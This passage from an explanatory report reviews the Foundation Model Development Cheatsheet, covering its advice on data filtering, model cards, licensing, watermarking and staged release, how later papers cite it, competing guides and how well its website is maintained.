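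The invented team may not need much filtering of this kind. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, and a 1-billion-parameter model is far below it. Filtering may also have less effect at this size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. If the team does filter, it will need a list of terms in its own language. If it adapts an existing model, filtering the new data won't remove knowledge from the model's earlier training.

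### Writing the model card

Longpre and colleagues want developers to release working code for running the model, and ideally for training and testing it too. They also want a model card, a standard document describing the model's purpose, how the developer made it and where it fails. In its card, the invented team should warn, for example, that the model's output sometimes includes made-up facts about local politicians.

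Developers often find these cards hard to write. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on open platforms. The interviewees were unsure what to report, how to measure it, and whether the original developer or the finetuner should do it. A better template would help only with the first problem.

Finetuned models often have less documentation than the models they came from, even though finetuning can make a model much less safe. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some finetuned versions were 21 times as likely as the original to produce toxic content. A team that finetunes a model should therefore repeat the safety tests and state in the model card which results are its own and which are copied.

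Many large companies set a poor example of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and the companies scored, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

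Companies that release a model's weights may disclose little else about it. Among companies that release open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. None of the companies scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test data.

### Choosing a licence

The team might like to use Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows almost any use. But it can't give others rights that it doesn't have. Suppose it had finetuned another team's model on synthetic data, with these terms attached:

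| Ingredient | Terms | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A responsible AI licence (RAIL) forbids certain uses and requires adapted versions to forbid them too | The team must pass on the restrictions, so it can't use Apache 2.0 alone |
| Finetuning questions | The dataset's licence allows only non-commercial use | The team can't safely promise companies that they may use the model |
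| Finetuning answers | A company's API produced them, and its terms forbid using them to train competing models | The team may have broken its contract, whatever licence it chooses |

The first restriction is the clearest. It is less certain whether a dataset's licence also applies to a model trained on the data. API terms bind the customer who accepted them, but may not bind someone who later downloads the model. Longpre and colleagues note that the law differs between countries and is still changing, and ask developers to document all such terms.

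Keeping the RAIL restrictions, allowing only non-commercial use, and listing all three sets of terms on the model card would be cautious, but it wouldn't undo a breach of the API contract. It would be better to replace the questions with ones licensed for commercial use, generate new answers with a model whose licence permits it, and finetune the base model again, which would leave only the base model's restrictions. Checking the terms before generating any data would have avoided this extra work.

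RAILs are also hard to enforce. The developer can't see how people use a downloaded model, and even if it discovers a violation, it may have to identify the user and sue in another country. Longpre and colleagues doubt that these licences are legally enforceable and see them mainly as a way to establish norms. The licences may still influence companies that want to avoid legal trouble, but they are unlikely to stop criminals.

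The Cheatsheet defines open source by a model's licence, and that definition now needs an update. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which also requires the developer to provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The invented team's original model could qualify if the team documented its data well. A model finetuned from a base model with undocumented training data would not qualify, even under Apache 2.0.

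### Monitoring and staged release

Some developers watermark a model's output. For text, the software slightly favours certain words in a hidden pattern that a matching detector can later recognize. Longpre and colleagues knew of no robust method for watermarking text, and they also worry about false accusations and people's right to write anonymously. Tse and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, people can run it on their own computers without the watermarking software, so the developer can't enforce watermarking. The absence of a watermark therefore wouldn't show that a person wrote the text.

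The team can instead publish guidance on suitable uses and give people a way to report harm. It could also ask people to apply before downloading the model, though this wouldn't stop them from sharing copies.

A trial before release would be more useful. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A small team could run a simpler trial by letting a local newsroom use the model on its website for a few weeks. This would also test the model in real use, as Longpre and colleagues recommend, while the team could still fix or withdraw it.

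## How the Cheatsheet has been received, used and kept up

The clearest sign of approval from other researchers is that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted Longpre and colleagues' paper. The journal asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would find the work interesting, and it doesn't require a major discovery. Acceptance is therefore some evidence for the paper's account of the field, such as its finding that evaluation tools neglect real-world use. It is much weaker evidence that following the guide will help a team build a better model, because the paper doesn't measure that.

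The journal also reviewed only the paper. The website accepts suggestions for new tools, and Ai2 promises that someone will review each one for relevance and quality. The criteria on Ai2's *Contribute* page match the paper's except that they leave out popularity, which new tools haven't had time to gain.

### How later papers cite it

Scopus, a commercial index of academic journals, includes Longpre and colleagues' paper. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, also lists it in an online citation library, so the paper has had some notice outside computer science. These listings help people find the guide, but how citing papers use it is more informative.

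Langlais and colleagues name the Cheatsheet as one of four guides they considered when they built Common Corpus, their collection of openly licensed text. They also cite it when they say that good documentation makes a dataset easier to reproduce, helps prevent misuse and helps later users. The Cheatsheet gives the same three reasons, so at least this piece of its advice reached them. But they check their own work against six practices from another of the four guides, by Baack and colleagues (2025).

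That choice wasn't necessarily a judgement against the Cheatsheet, since Baack and colleagues wrote specifically about open datasets, and their co-authors included Langlais and Biderman. Common Corpus is still useful evidence of outside interest because it came from PleIAs, a French company with no authors on the Cheatsheet. The two groups aren't entirely separate, though, as Catherine Arnett worked on Common Corpus at PleIAs and later joined EleutherAI.

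The citations in Casper and colleagues' paper on open-weight models are weaker evidence of influence, because four of the Cheatsheet's authors also worked on that paper. It cites the guide twice, each time alongside other works. The first citation is for proposals about risk-management frameworks, which is an odd description of a catalogue of tools. The second supports the general claim that filtering harmful training data makes models safer. Neither passage depends on the Cheatsheet in particular. Casper and colleagues draw on four other works to classify the available safeguards, and they leave the Cheatsheet out of their table comparing what earlier guides covered.

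Neither paper criticises the guide directly, though Casper and colleagues' point about removable filters undercuts its ranking of protections.

### Whether developers follow it

Nobody appears to have published a study, survey or developer's account showing that the Cheatsheet changed what a team did. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for Longpre and colleagues' paper listed no linked models, datasets, demonstration apps or collections. Developers can link a model or dataset to the paper by putting the paper's address in its description, so apparently none had done this.

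This is only weak evidence that developers ignore the guide, because someone who finds a deduplication program through the Cheatsheet will normally credit the program, not the Cheatsheet. When a project does what the guide recommends, that is also weak evidence that the guide influenced it. The Armenian team trained its models with Megatron, which the Cheatsheet recommends, but Megatron was already well known. The Common Pile follows much of the guide's advice on licensing, but five of the guide's authors worked on the dataset and presumably already knew that advice.

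Researchers could get a better answer by recruiting 40 small teams that were about to build a model, giving the guide to 20 of them at random, and counting how many teams in each half published their test scripts. Random assignment would be important because teams that look for a guide to responsible development are probably already more careful than average, so simply comparing readers with non-readers would make the guide look more effective than it is.

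An easier method would be to count how often visitors follow a link from the website to a tool. That would measure interest, but not whether people used the tool or used it well.

### Other guides a developer might choose

The Cheatsheet has several competitors besides Baack and colleagues' list. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, publishes *Deployment Guidance*. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) is a more formal document for developers. EleutherAI's Cookbook covers the engineering of training.

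| Guide | Main audience | Form | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheatsheet | Small and mid-sized teams | Brief advice and more than 250 links | Some of the advice, from the released model and its documents |
| Baack and colleagues | People who build open datasets | Recommended practices | The dataset and its documentation |
| Partnership on AI | Organisations that provide models | Safety practices, fitted to the type of model and release | Mostly what the provider chooses to disclose |
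| *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* | Foundation-model developers | Risk-management guidance | Mostly what the developer chooses to disclose |
| EleutherAI's Cookbook | Engineers who train models | Explanations and scripts | The scripts' results |

The Cheatsheet's homepage, by Longpre and colleagues, has 33 points of advice and background, some much easier to check than others. For example, anyone can see whether a model card reports energy use and carbon emissions separately, but outsiders can't tell whether a team was "thoughtful about the effects of train-time decisions". Many of the other points are background facts about the field, so there is nothing in them for a developer to comply with.

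A short list of practices is easier for developers to answer, but they can be generous to themselves. Langlais and colleagues take from Baack and colleagues the practice of following and recording "preference signals", which are owners' stated wishes about the use of their work, such as a website's instructions to AI companies' crawlers. In response, they point to their records of sources and licences. Those records are useful, but they may miss an owner's current wishes. A blogger who chose an open licence in 2012 may since have asked AI companies to stay away, and the licence field wouldn't show it.

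Another practice is to involve local communities in finding sources. In response, Langlais and colleagues mention the variety of languages, the quality of the sources and the absence of machine-translated text, but they don't mention communities. Some of their other answers are more concrete. For example, they released many of the tools they had built for the corpus, so readers can download and test them.

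The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* suits a company with staff to manage risks. It bases its guidance on published research, industry practice, feedback and "ultimately our own judgment", so its choices are as subjective as the Cheatsheet's. It describes good practice as likely to change substantially. It also treats open release as one of the hardest areas, and points out that a developer can't recall a model whose weights have leaked any more than one it released openly.

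Partnership on AI's guidance starts from harms such as misinformation, damage to workers and automated crime, and aims to turn shared safety principles into practical steps for providers. It would be more useful for planning a release than for choosing software. The Cookbook is the easiest of the five to test, because its scripts estimate how much memory and computation a training run will need, and an engineer can compare those estimates with actual use. But it gives little help with licences, harms or documentation.

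The invented team with its small language would do better to use the Cheatsheet to find tools for building its dataset, and Baack and colleagues' list to check the result.

### How well the website is maintained

EleutherAI introduced the Cheatsheet as a "living resource" and promised recognition to anyone who added to it. In August 2025, its homepage still described it as "actively maintained". Ai2 hosts the website on its own domain, where the *Contribute* page was online in May 2026. Other details, however, suggest that nobody was maintaining the site closely.

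In May 2026, almost two years after Longpre and colleagues posted the paper, the *Contribute* page still said "Citation coming soon". Its instructions for adding many tools at once also conflicted with those in Ai2's *The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, the introduction to the website's code on GitHub. Under the GitHub instructions, as of November 2025, contributors were to put bulk additions in a content folder. Under the website's instructions, as of May 2026, they were to put them in a single data file elsewhere. A volunteer who followed the wrong instructions could prepare dozens of entries that never appeared. Anyone suggesting a single tool can avoid the problem by using the upload form.

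The number of outside contributors is unclear. In November 2025, Ai2's GitHub page listed six contributors to the code. Ai2's credits name three people for the website, so if all three are among the six, at most three others have changed the code directly, and they may be colleagues. The count would not include people who used the upload form. The credits page has no separate list of later contributors, but acknowledgement is optional, so some may have gone unlisted.

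Ai2 created a simpler list, *Awesome Open (Source) Language Models*, for a conference tutorial in December 2024 and last updated it in September 2025. By then, 345 GitHub users had bookmarked it. The list covers only open language models and their links, so it needs less work than the Cheatsheet, which covers every stage of development in text, vision and speech.

A rough calculation shows how much work it would take to maintain the Cheatsheet. Suppose that each year 10% of the tools that are still current go out of date, because their owners abandon them or something better replaces them. Of 250 tools collected in March 2024, about 187 (250 × 0.9^2.75) would still be current in December 2026, and 63 would be out of date. Checking all 250 at 15 minutes each would take a maintainer more than 60 hours. The maintainer would also have to find replacements, and would need to know speech and vision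 as well as text.

Perspective API is due to close, so an up-to-date Cheatsheet should already include a warning not to build on it. Checking for that warning is an easy way to see whether anyone is maintaining the guide.

### A fixed paper and a changing list

In their review of the field, Longpre and colleagues criticize "standalone, flashy, one-off projects", which they blame on the way researchers earn credit. They also write that people often neglect datasets after the first release, and recommend a plan for maintenance. The same incentives apply to the Cheatsheet. Its 23 authors each have credit for a journal article, but someone who fixes a broken link in 2026 gets at most an acknowledgment on a website. The *Contribute* page lists only Longpre as a contact for questions, so the guide may depend heavily on one person's spare time.

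Anyone can read the paper years later to see what Langlais or Casper and their colleagues were citing, even if the website has changed or disappeared. However, Casper and colleagues' reference list dates the paper February 2025, when Longpre and colleagues last revised it, so a reader who saw only the reference would think the collection was almost a year newer than it is.

The website's maintainers can remove a dead tool in minutes, but a citation to the site leads to whatever the site contains when someone follows it. In November 2025, its GitHub repository had no published releases (numbered versions that stay fixed). Readers could reconstruct an old version from the repository's record of changes, but few would take the trouble.

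Publishing dated editions would reduce both problems. The maintainers could check the whole list once a year, publish the result as a numbered release, and name the people who checked it. Readers could then see how old the advice was, authors could cite the edition they used, and the maintainers would get some of the credit that now goes mainly to the original paper. An annual edition would still miss tools that closed or changed during the year, so the website would need corrections between editions. Someone would also have to pay for the work. The Omidyar Network's grant supported part of the original effort, but neither the paper nor the website describes funding for upkeep.
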